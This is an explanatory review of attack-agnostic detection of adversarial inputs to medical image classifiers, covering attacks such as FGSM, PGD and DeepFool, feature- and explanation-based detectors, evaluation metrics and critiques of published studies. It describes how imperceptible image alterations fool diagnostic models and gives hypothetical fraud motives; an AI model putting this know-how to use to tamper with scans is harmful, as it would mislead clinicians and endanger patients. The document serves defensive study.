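# Attack-agnostic detection of adversarial inputs to medical machine-learning classifiers

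## Adversarial inputs in medicine and what a detector has to do

An adversarial input is a scan, signal or patient record that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. A clean input is an unaltered one. The alteration is usually too small for a person to see. For example, an altered chest X-ray can look the same to a radiologist as the original, even though the classifier's answer changes from "collapsed lung" to "no finding". An attack-agnostic detector is a program that tries to flag adversarial inputs without knowing how the attacker made them.

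*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an influential explanation of why such small changes work. If a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can nudge every pixel by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, so that every nudge raises the total. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε × m × n. A 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so with ε at 0.02 and m at 0.01 the total rises by about 10. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by less than 0.05, because the nudges mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

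This section concerns classifiers already in use. Tampering with a classifier's training data is a separate problem called data poisoning. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review of machine learning in clinical radiology, distinguishes it from "evasion" attacks, which happen at deployment.

### Three classifiers and who might want to fool them

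Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. The first detected diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye (fundus images). The second detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin lesions. Their accuracy on clean test images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively.

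The researchers then altered the test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. With full access to the classifiers, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on all three tasks. When the researchers instead prepared the altered images on a separately trained model and then fed them to the target, accuracy fell to 0.01% on fundus images, 15.1% on X-rays and 37.9% on skin lesions. The separate model had the same architecture as the target, which helps the attacker. That architecture may not be hard to guess, though, since most developers of medical image classifiers adapt one of a few standard networks.

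The classifiers' confidence averaged between 90% and 96% on clean images and 100% on images altered with full access to the classifier. A hospital that sent only low-confidence predictions to a doctor would therefore have caught practically none of the altered images.

Finlayson and colleagues gave hypothetical examples of why someone might attack a medical classifier. If an insurer required a classifier to confirm each diagnosis, a dermatologist paid per procedure could alter borderline images so that the answer always favours surgery. Such fraud already happens without adversarial images, and they cite a Florida dermatologist who received 22 years in prison after more than three thousand unnecessary operations. A company running a cancer trial could alter chest scans so that an algorithm measuring tumours reports the result the company wants. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal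 images so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it would have to cover.

Swapping in another patient's scan would be simpler than making an adversarial change, but software could check the scan against the patient's earlier images, since retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An adversarial change preserves those identifying features.

### The attacks, and what an attacker has to know

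*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an adversarial input as x + δ, where x is the clean input and δ the change, such that the classifier's answer for x + δ is wrong and the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε. In most medical imaging studies ε, the perturbation size, is the largest change the attack may make to any one pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe two other common distance measures, the number of pixels changed and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two images. None of the three matches human perception perfectly.

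Six attacks recur in the medical literature on detection:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then moves all pixels at once by ε. It is quick, and its inventors did not design it to find the smallest possible change.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats the FGSM step several times with smaller moves.
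- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes repeated small steps, but starts from a random point near the clean image and pulls the result back whenever a step exceeds ε. Finlayson and colleagues used it for the results above.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong answer, weighing the size of the change against its success.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the boundaries between classes as if they were flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the answer changes.
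- LAVA, which *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced, alters coded patient records that extend over time. It changes as few entries as possible and picks them so as to avoid notice.

Two papers that report results against Carlini-Wagner (CW) may not have run the same attack. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) ran a version that respects a fixed ε and moves in PGD-like steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner's best-known version minimises the Euclidean distance and has no fixed limit. For LAVA, a per-pixel limit has no obvious counterpart, because a diagnosis code is either in the record or not. The natural measure is the number of entries changed.

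Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's full design and parameters and can compute which changes to an input most increase its error. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this information and usually crafts the input on a surrogate model, then transfers it to the target, as *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) describes. Finlayson and colleagues did this in their second experiment. An attacker who can submit inputs and see the answers can instead probe the classifier repeatedly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found its best models noticeably more resistant to attackers limited to such queries than to those who could compute gradients.

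Here, "white-box" and "black-box" describe how much the attacker knows about the classifier, not the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and tries to fool it as well as the classifier, is harder to stop than any of the listed attacks in its standard form.

### Where the detector sits

A detector checks the input before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. It computes a score, a single number that should be higher for adversarial inputs than for clean ones, and compares it with a cut-off. The classifier's answer is accepted if the score is below the cut-off, and the case goes to a human reader if it is above. The detector does not recover the right diagnosis itself. Dong and colleagues treat detection as a yes-or-no classification, separate from adversarial training, which retrains the diagnostic classifier to give correct answers on altered inputs.

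Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, detect adversarial scans by adding faint random noise to each scan and scoring it by how far the classifier's prediction moves. A clean scan's prediction should barely change, while an adversarial scan's tends to move back towards the original class. They suggest a cut-off of twice the standard deviation of the scores on clean images, reasoning that about 95% of clean images should fall within it. Averaged over four attacks, three types of scan and three networks, the method flagged 94.8% of adversarial images and 3.0% of clean ones. The researchers add that the settings should depend on whether a user cares more about catching attacks or avoiding false alarms.

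Referral to a human makes sense because the alteration is usually invisible, so a radiologist can still diagnose from an adversarial X-ray. But the radiologist cannot tell by looking whether the flag was right, especially in borderline cases where specialists already disagree. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that imaging devices store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every image at capture. Comparing fingerprints would reveal tampering after capture, but not before it. Finlayson and colleagues also tested visible patches, like printed stickers, that an attacker could fix to a camera lens. The fingerprint would still match in that case because the captured image would already include the patch. Such patches are conspicuous and ignore any per-pixel limit, so they fall outside the definition of a slight change.

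A scan can be unusual without being adversarial, for example because the machine is new, the disease is rare, or the patient moved. Many detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, so these scans also get higher scores. If a detector flags one, that counts as a false alarm, even if the hospital would have welcomed a second reading.

Classifiers also make mistakes without being attacked. The skin-lesion classifier above was wrong on about one clean image in eight. A detector of adversarial inputs doesn't have to catch those errors, but they can distort a test of the detector. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack that can aim for any wrong class doesn't need to change the other 20% of images. If a researcher labels these unchanged images "adversarial", the same images appear in both the clean and adversarial sets, and no detector can tell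 them apart. A cleaner test starts only with images that the classifier gets right.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial (the numbers are invented for the example).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 90 of 135, or 67%. Some papers report only accuracy, the share of all inputs sorted correctly. Accuracy is 94.5% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 inputs are clean.

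Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test, while detection rate and false-positive rate do not. If the same detector had been tested on 100 adversarial and 100 clean inputs, it would have raised 95 flags, 90 of them correct, for a precision of about 95%. Researchers often test on balanced sets like this, but attacks in a hospital would presumably be rare, so most flags could be false.

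These figures all apply to a single cut-off. To compare detectors without choosing one, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the cut-off changes. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%, while a value well below 50% means that the detector tends to score clean inputs higher than adversarial ones. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low false-positive rates a clinic would want.

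The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, here called recall, and the AUPR is the area under that curve. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of adversarial inputs in the test (10% in the table above), rather than 50%. The AUPR is also used for diagnostic classifiers, with patients who have the condition in place of adversarial inputs. For example, LAVA cut the AUPR of its target models from 0.5 to 0.08.

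### Four meanings of "attack-agnostic"

How a researcher built and tuned a detector matters as much as these scores, and here the label "attack-agnostic" covers four rather different practices:

1. The researcher trains the detector on examples of an attack and tests it on the same attack. This does not qualify, whatever the paper's title.
2. The researcher trains on one attack and tests on another. The detector has seen adversarial inputs, but not of the sort in the test.
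3. The researcher trains on clean inputs only, but chooses the cut-off or some other setting by looking at results on adversarial ones.
4. The researcher uses clean inputs alone for everything, settings and cut-off included, and adversarial inputs appear only in the final test.

Ma and colleagues, for instance, ran the first two types of experiment on the same medical images, training detectors on one attack and testing them on that attack and on others.

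The gap between the first two meanings can be large. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested an older detector on non-medical images, once with separate tuning for each attack and once without. The detector measures how far an input's deep features (the numbers a network computes in its inner layers) lie from their usual values. Without separate tuning, its average AUC fell from 78.9% to 38.9% on ResNet34, a standard image network, which is worse than guessing, but fell only about five points on another network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. The FGSM figures are identical in both versions on all four networks, which suggests that the "agnostic" version reused its FGSM settings for the other attacks. If so, it belongs under the second meaning.

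The difficulty of an unseen-attack test depends on which attacks the researcher holds back. A detector trained on FGSM can fail on PGD, even though *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical imaging models, classes PGD among the iterative extensions of FGSM. On ResNet34, the untuned detector scored 91.9% against FGSM and 13.1% against PGD. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are less closely related to FGSM. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes these two attacks make tend to follow the edges in an image, while those made by FGSM, BIM and PGD look more like noise. A test limited to the FGSM family therefore gives little evidence of how well a detector handles Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool.

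The third meaning is the easiest to overlook, because such detectors are often called "zero-shot" or "unsupervised". Krakover and colleagues' own method uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to compare each image with phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and needs only 200 clean images for calibration. But they picked the phrases by performance on a validation set, and chose the rule for combining the phrase scores using adversarial images from several attacks. The noise detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska has a similar problem. Its cut-off comes from clean images, but the main results use the noise level that the paper labels "best", which presumably means the one that best separated attacked images from clean ones. Such choices leak much less information than training on attacks does, but it is hard to say how much they inflate the results unless someone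 repeats the tests with settings fixed in advance.

Detectors in the same paper can also fit different meanings of "attack-agnostic". Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, use the term for a method that generalises to different attacks without retraining. Their detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Some are networks that learn to distinguish the SHAP values of adversarial inputs from those of genuine ones. These fit the first or second meaning, depending on the test. Others are autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild their input, trained only on the SHAP values of genuine inputs. Only the autoencoders can fit the fourth meaning, provided the cut-off was also set using clean data.

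## Detectors that measure how unusual the classifier's internal features are

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces the prediction. The numbers from the inner layers, called deep features, can be treated as the image's coordinates in a space with many dimensions. For example, the second-to-last layer of Ma and colleagues' classifiers has 128 features, so each scan becomes a point in 128 dimensions.

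A feature-based detector records where the features of clean images lie and flags any input whose features fall elsewhere. In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, Li and Zhu illustrate why this might work. They passed a chest X-ray and an adversarial copy of it through DenseNet-121, a standard image network. The two images looked the same, but the copy's features were visibly noisier from the first block of layers on, and Li and Zhu argue that the noise grows from layer to layer. When they plotted the final layer's features for many X-rays, the clean and adversarial images formed separate groups.

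An attack doesn't necessarily separate an image's features from those of clean images. To change the classifier's output from "collapsed lung" to "no finding", it has to move the features across the boundary between the two classes. In principle, it could move them into the middle of the features of clean "no finding" images, where this kind of detector would miss them. Only experiments can show where attacks actually leave the features.

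### Four ways to score an input

Kernel density measures how closely clean images crowd around the new input:

KD(x) = (1/N) × Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²)

Here z(x) is the features of the input x, the double bars mean straight-line distance, and the sum runs over the N training images x′ in the class the classifier predicts for x. Each training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are very close to those of x, and almost 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. With σ set to 1, an image at distance 1 adds 0.37 and an image at distance 3 adds about 0.0001. A low density is suspicious because it means few clean images of the predicted class have features similar to those of x.

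Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances to the n nearest neighbours, r₁ up to rₙ, and ignores how large they are overall:

LID(x) = −1 / [(1/n) × Σ log(rᵢ / rₙ)]

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data around it has. The estimate depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the count if the points lie along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. If they lie at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, it is about 15. A point outside the cluster of clean images tends to get a high value because its nearest clean images are all about equally far away. *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks against newer image networks,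 similarly says that adversarial inputs often take more dimensions to describe than normal ones.

The Mahalanobis distance compares the input with the average of the clean features, μ, and takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

D(x) = √[(z(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z(x) − μ)]

C is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and how much features vary together. Suppose two features have variances 4 and 0.25, no covariance and an average of (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4. A value of 2 is normal for the first feature, whose standard deviation is 2, but far outside the usual range for the second, whose standard deviation is 0.5.

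*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) turned this distance into a detector. For each layer, the method computes an average for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It finds the class average nearest to the input, changes the input slightly to reduce that distance, and measures the squared distance again. It then takes a weighted sum of the results from all layers. The weights come from logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial examples, so the best-known Mahalanobis detector, in its original form, is not trained on clean data alone. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a single average for all classes works almost as well as one per class, and that a detector trained on FGSM also generalised well to other attacks.

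A Gaussian detector fits a multidimensional bell curve to the clean features and flags inputs to which the curve assigns a low probability density. For m features, the logarithm of that density is

log p(x) = −½ × [D(x)² + log |C| + m log 2π]

where |C| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. Only D(x)², the squared Mahalanobis distance, depends on the input. A single Gaussian therefore ranks images in exactly the same order as the Mahalanobis distance from one overall average, and the two names describe one detector. Li and Zhu used the logarithm for a practical reason. With their 1,024 features, the density itself is so close to zero that a computer rounds it down to nothing.

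One bell curve fits badly if the clean images form several clumps. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, fitted a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of several bell curves) to each class of retinal scan. Like Li and Zhu, they used only clean images for the fit.

### Near-perfect scores on three kinds of medical image

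Ma and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test detection on medical images. They trained classifiers for the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues, on fundus images, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Each was a version of ResNet-50, a standard network, pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. The attacks, all white-box, were FGSM, BIM, PGD and the fixed-ε version of Carlini-Wagner. All but FGSM pushed accuracy below 0.5% on every task without changing any pixel by more than 1/255.

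The researchers attacked only images that the classifier got right, and split the images into training and test sets for the detectors. Before they removed the images that the classifier got wrong, the training sets held 8,515 fundus images, 6,706 X-rays and 426 skin photographs, and the test sets held 2,129, 1,677 and 107. They compared four detectors. The first applied logistic regression to kernel density, and the second applied it to LID scores from every layer. The third fed the raw deep features to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The fourth fed "quantised" features, rounded to a few coarse levels, to a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups. The AUCs, in per cent, were as follows:

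| Detector | Images | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Fundus | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| | Chest X-ray | 99.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| | Skin | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| LID | Fundus | 94.20 | 99.63 | 99.52 | 99.20 |
| | Chest X-ray | 78.40 | 96.92 | 95.20 | 96.74 |
| | Skin | 64.83 | 95.37 | 92.72 | 95.90 |
| Raw features | Fundus | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
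| | Chest X-ray | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| | Skin | 98.65 | 99.77 | 99.48 | 99.78 |
| Quantised features | Fundus | 98.87 | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
| | Chest X-ray | 87.63 | 96.35 | 92.07 | 99.16 |
| | Skin | 86.53 | 89.27 | 95.45 | 93.92 |

Kernel density always scored at least 99%, and the raw features alone did nearly as well. LID did poorly against FGSM, the crudest of the four attacks. Ma and colleagues report that such detectors often score below 80% on everyday photographs against some of the same attacks. Medical images thus seemed easier to attack than photographs, since they needed smaller changes, but the attacks also seemed easier to detect.

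The table shows results for detectors trained and tested on the same attack. The researchers also trained detectors on only FGSM or only PGD and tested them on the other three attacks. The AUC was 100% in every case, on all three kinds of image. Taken at face value, this means a hospital could train a detector on one easy attack and detect the other three.

### What could have raised those scores

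Every detector in the experiment was trained on adversarial examples, so the figures in the table measure how well each one detects a familiar attack. Li, Pan and Zhu argued in 2020 that such detectors are effective only against attacks they were trained on. The cross-attack experiment should address this criticism, but it is also flawed.

For that experiment, Ma and colleagues used the same underlying images in training and testing. They trained a detector on FGSM versions of all the images, then tested it on PGD versions. The clean examples in the two stages were presumably identical, in which case a random forest could memorise them and treat everything else as adversarial. The results look suspicious because the scores rose on unfamiliar attacks, which should be harder to detect. On skin images, the raw-feature detector scored between 98.65% and 99.78% on attacks it had trained on, while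 the score on unfamiliar attacks was 100%. The cross-attack detectors had somewhat more training images, which may explain part of the rise, but the reuse of images could easily have inflated the scores. It is also unclear which detector produced the cross-attack scores, because Ma and colleagues attribute them to the quantised features in the text and to the raw features in the table caption. If the text is right, the rise is even stranger, since the quantised features had scored as low as 86.53% on familiar attacks.

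Ma and colleagues computed the detection features in batches of 100 images. Batching should not affect kernel density or raw features, because a trained network normally handles each image separately and the density depends on a fixed set of training images. But LID normally takes an image's nearest neighbours from its batch, so the image's score depends on the other images in the batch. A laboratory batch might include the clean original of an adversarial image, which a hospital would not normally have. That could inflate LID's detection results, although LID still did worst of the four detectors against FGSM.

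The chest X-ray classifier's results are also odd, because it was right on 94.0% of clean images but its AUC for telling pneumothorax from no finding was only 61.3%, not far above guessing. These figures can both be true only if one class is much larger than the other and the classifier gets most images right by nearly always predicting the larger class. This is a reason to be careful about applying the result to better classifiers, although a poor diagnostic classifier does not in itself make adversarial images easier to spot. Another reason is that Le Traon and co-authors at the University of Luxembourg found that the apparent robustness of chest X-ray classifiers varies widely with the dataset, the architecture and the measure.

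The imbalance behind those two figures is more worrying. If the classifier correctly calls almost all the clean X-rays in the test "no finding", almost all successful attacks change that answer to "pneumothorax". A detector trained on clean and attacked X-rays could then do well by flagging every image the classifier calls "pneumothorax", since the features near the output reveal the prediction. It would also flag nearly every real case of pneumothorax. Ma and colleagues did not break their results down by predicted class, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

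### A detector that never saw an attack

Li and Zhu's experiment avoids most of these problems. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions, and trained DenseNet-121 on 70% of it. They fitted a single Gaussian to the features of clean training images and set the cut-off so that 95% of those images would pass. They used adversarial images only in the final test, which included 1,000 clean test images and an adversarial version of each.

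They ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, a variant of BIM that carries part of each step into the next. No pixel changed by more than 0.02 in the white-box test or 0.05 in the black-box test, for which the researchers prepared the images on a different network, ResNet-50. They report F1 scores, which combine detection rate and precision into one number between 0 and 1.

| Gaussian detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MIM |
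|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Black-box attack | 0.958 | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.957 |

The three scores of 0.975 match what a detector would get if it flagged all 1,000 adversarial images and 50 of the clean ones, the 5% that the cut-off allows. If the false-positive rate was about 5% throughout, the lowest score, 0.903 for black-box PGD, corresponds to a detection rate of about 86%, and the white-box FGSM score to about 92%. The Gaussian also beat two general-purpose outlier detectors, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, on every attack. Their lowest scores were 0.754 and 0.735, both on black-box PGD.

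These results are good, but not as good as those of Ma and colleagues. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, attacks that take many steps were the easiest to detect. When the attacker worked on a substitute network, PGD, a many-step attack, became the hardest to detect, even with a larger perturbation size. Li and Zhu explain that many small steps maximise the disturbance in the features of whichever network the attacker is using. If that network is a substitute, less of the disturbance carries over to the real classifier, whose features the detector measures.

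Some of the missed attacks may have been harmless, because Li and Zhu made adversarial versions of all 1,000 clean images without checking that the classifier's answers changed. The transferred (black-box) attacks also did less damage than the white-box ones. The classifier's average AUC across the 14 conditions was 0.817 on clean images. With no detector in place, it fell to 0.59–0.70 on the mix of clean and attacked images when the attacks were white-box, and to 0.72–0.75 when they were black-box.

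The classifier's AUC on the images that the detector accepted was 0.820, slightly higher than on clean images alone. Li and Zhu suggest that the clean images the detector wrongly rejected were at the edge of the normal range and were also hard to classify. If so, patients with such images are more likely to be affected by false alarms.

Li, Pan and Zhu's mixture detector performed worse on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. For an ordinarily trained classifier under PGD attack with a perturbation size of 0.005, the detector's AUPR averaged 85.2%, compared with around 50% for guessing. It did better as part of a system that also retrained the classifier.

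### Why attacks on medical images may be easy to detect

Ma and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. Their maps of deep features show large active areas for everyday photographs and small, simple ones for medical images, so a slight distortion is easier to see in the medical maps. They also used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image most responsible for a prediction. In a photograph of a cat, an attack moved the marked region from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the medical images, attacks moved it from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. According to Ma and colleagues, attacks disturb wide regions outside the lesion, which produces features that no clean image has.

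The evidence for this is mostly visual and rests on a handful of example images. Li and Zhu add the simpler reason that hospitals take X-rays in standard positions with standard exposure, while photographs vary in lighting and angle. The features of clean medical images should therefore lie close together, so even a modest shift would take an image outside the usual range.

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, give a mathematical account. Take a classifier with two classes, healthy (0) and diseased (1), and let its last layer multiply each feature zᵢ by a weight wᵢ₀ for healthy and wᵢ₁ for diseased. An attacker who wants the answer "diseased" minimises a loss that is large when the probability of that answer, p₁, is small. The slope of this loss with respect to the feature zᵢ is

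(1 − p₁) × (wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

The factor 1 − p₁ is always positive and a trained classifier's weights do not change, so the slope keeps the same sign throughout the attack. Every step pushes the feature up if its weight for "diseased" is the larger one, and down otherwise. With more than two classes, Yao and colleagues could prove this only for features whose weight for the attacker's chosen class is at least as large as for any other class.

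They then measured whether real attacks behave this way. On fundus images, the features moved in similar directions from one BIM step to the next and from one attack to another. In a separate stress test, they used BIM only to push the average feature value as far up or down as possible. The features of fundus images and chest X-rays moved much further than those of everyday photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On this account, attacks push the features of all images in a consistent direction, and medical images end up further out because their features are easier to move.

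This makes Ma and colleagues' cross-attack result more believable. If FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all shift features the same way, a detector trained on one should detect the others, even on new images. The underlying effect may be real even if the 100% scores are inflated.

The derivation predicts the direction in which an attack pushes the features, but not how far they move. BIM and PGD use only the sign of the slope at each pixel, so in the two-class case they keep pushing at full strength after the classifier's answer has changed, for as many steps as the attacker has set. DeepFool stops as soon as the answer changes, so it should leave the features much closer to those of clean images, but none of the experiments so far included it. Ma and colleagues' own explanation is limited in a similar way because it depends on attacks that disturb the area outside the lesion, while *LatAtk*,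 a more recent attack on medical images, concentrates on the lesion itself.

### Whether the finding held

Later work supports the finding that common attacks on medical images leave traces in the classifier's deep features. However, it does not show that detectors generally achieve near-perfect scores, and the DeepFool attack is the clearest exception.

Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, compared the Mahalanobis detector with LID on microscope images of blood cells, half of them infected with malaria. They used 27,558 images and two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-18. The AUCs, in per cent, were these:

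| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.98 | 99.68 | 83.56 | 99.35 |
| LID | 97.30 | 96.68 | 78.01 | 89.64 |

The paper gives the same AUCs for both networks, although all its other figures differ between them, so one set is probably a copying error. The weakness on DeepFool also appears in a measure other than AUC. At a setting that classified 95% of one group (clean or adversarial) correctly, the Mahalanobis detector classified only about 76% of the other group correctly on both networks. LID classified 74% correctly on VGG-19 and 64% on ResNet-18. The Mahalanobis detector learned the weights for combining its layers from a validation set that presumably contained adversarial images, so a version built from clean images alone might do worse.

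The DeepFool result fits the idea that features shift less when the attack stops early. It also agrees with *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, which found that larger perturbations to cancer images were easier to detect.

In the most direct recent test on medical images, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska ran a Mahalanobis detector alongside their noise test on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and fundus images. They tried it on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The detector performed well against typical white-box attacks, but for every network it was less accurate and raised more false alarms than the noise test, which itself missed some attacks.

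The researchers give no figures for the shortfall, so it is impossible to tell how large it was. They were also comparing an older method with their own. To save computation, they used features from only one layer of the vision transformer, compared with three layers of the other networks, which may have put the Mahalanobis detector at a disadvantage on the transformer.

On MIMIC-CXR, another collection of chest X-rays, kernel density also fell short of its earlier near-perfect results and did worse than the SHAP-based detector of Watson and Al Moubayed.

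The evidence from outside medicine is less favourable. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, plotted the features of everyday photographs at successive layers of ResNet-50, the network Ma and colleagues had used. The features of the one adversarial image in the plot lay among those of the clean images, and separated from them only after the researchers trained extra layers to sharpen the differences between classes. A single image can't show how common this problem is, but the plot suggests that the clear separation Ma and colleagues saw has more to do with medical images than with the network. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on vision sensors, says that Mahalanobis and LID detectors often get worse on deeper networks and more complex data, but does not test this.

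With vision transformers, an adversarial image's features may not be unusual. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) altered fundus images imperceptibly so that their features closely matched those of a chosen image from another class. A healthy retina could end up with nearly the same features as a diseased one. The researchers did not test a detector, but any score that measures distance from clean images would barely distinguish the altered image, because its features lie close to those of a clean one. Standard attacks do not aim for particular features, but attackers who know about the detector have a reason to. Yao and colleagues built an attack on medical images that keeps the altered images' features close to those of clean images, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found that a similar approach defeats a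 Mahalanobis detector on small everyday photographs.

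## Detectors that read explanations of the prediction

An attack that barely changes an image may still change which parts of it the classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier labels a chest X-ray "collapsed lung" mainly because of a dark area at the edge of the lung. If an attack changes the label to "no finding", the new label may rest on faint patterns scattered across the image. A detector could estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction and flag any input with an unusual pattern of contributions.

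Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, base this hypothesis on a distinction between robust and non-robust patterns. A robust pattern, such as the wheels of a car, is hard to alter without a visible change. A non-robust pattern also helps to predict the class, but people don't notice it and a tiny change can destroy it. Small attacks can alter little except non-robust patterns, so predictions for adversarial images should depend more on them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, offer a compatible explanation. They conjecture that attacks push an image into a region where the classifier's output is unstable.

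The four detectors below use this idea. They were developed on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and, in one case, network traffic records, so their results don't show how well they would work in a hospital. Watson and Al Moubayed's detectors apply the idea to medical data.

### How to score the parts of an input

An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to the prediction. The simplest way to get one is leave-one-out, which removes a single part and measures how far the prediction falls:

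φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts for the full input. "Removing" a pixel means replacing it with a fixed value, such as black.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia from two findings, A and B. The estimate is 0.1 with neither finding, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. For a patient with both findings, leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.6, because removing A lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.3. It gives B a score of 0.4, because removing B lowers the estimate to 0.5. The scores add up to 1.0, although the two findings together raised the estimate by only 0.8, because leave-one-out counts the extra 0.2 from their combination twice. Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. If two parts of the input carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so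 both score zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each part contributes. Adding A first raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. Adding it second raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6, so its average contribution is 0.5. B adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, an average of 0.3. The two values add up to exactly 0.8.

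For n parts, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those parts are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

Computing exact Shapley values takes 2ⁿ predictions for an input with n parts, so two findings require four predictions and thirty parts require more than a billion. This makes exact values infeasible to compute for images, and the methods known as SHAP only estimate them.

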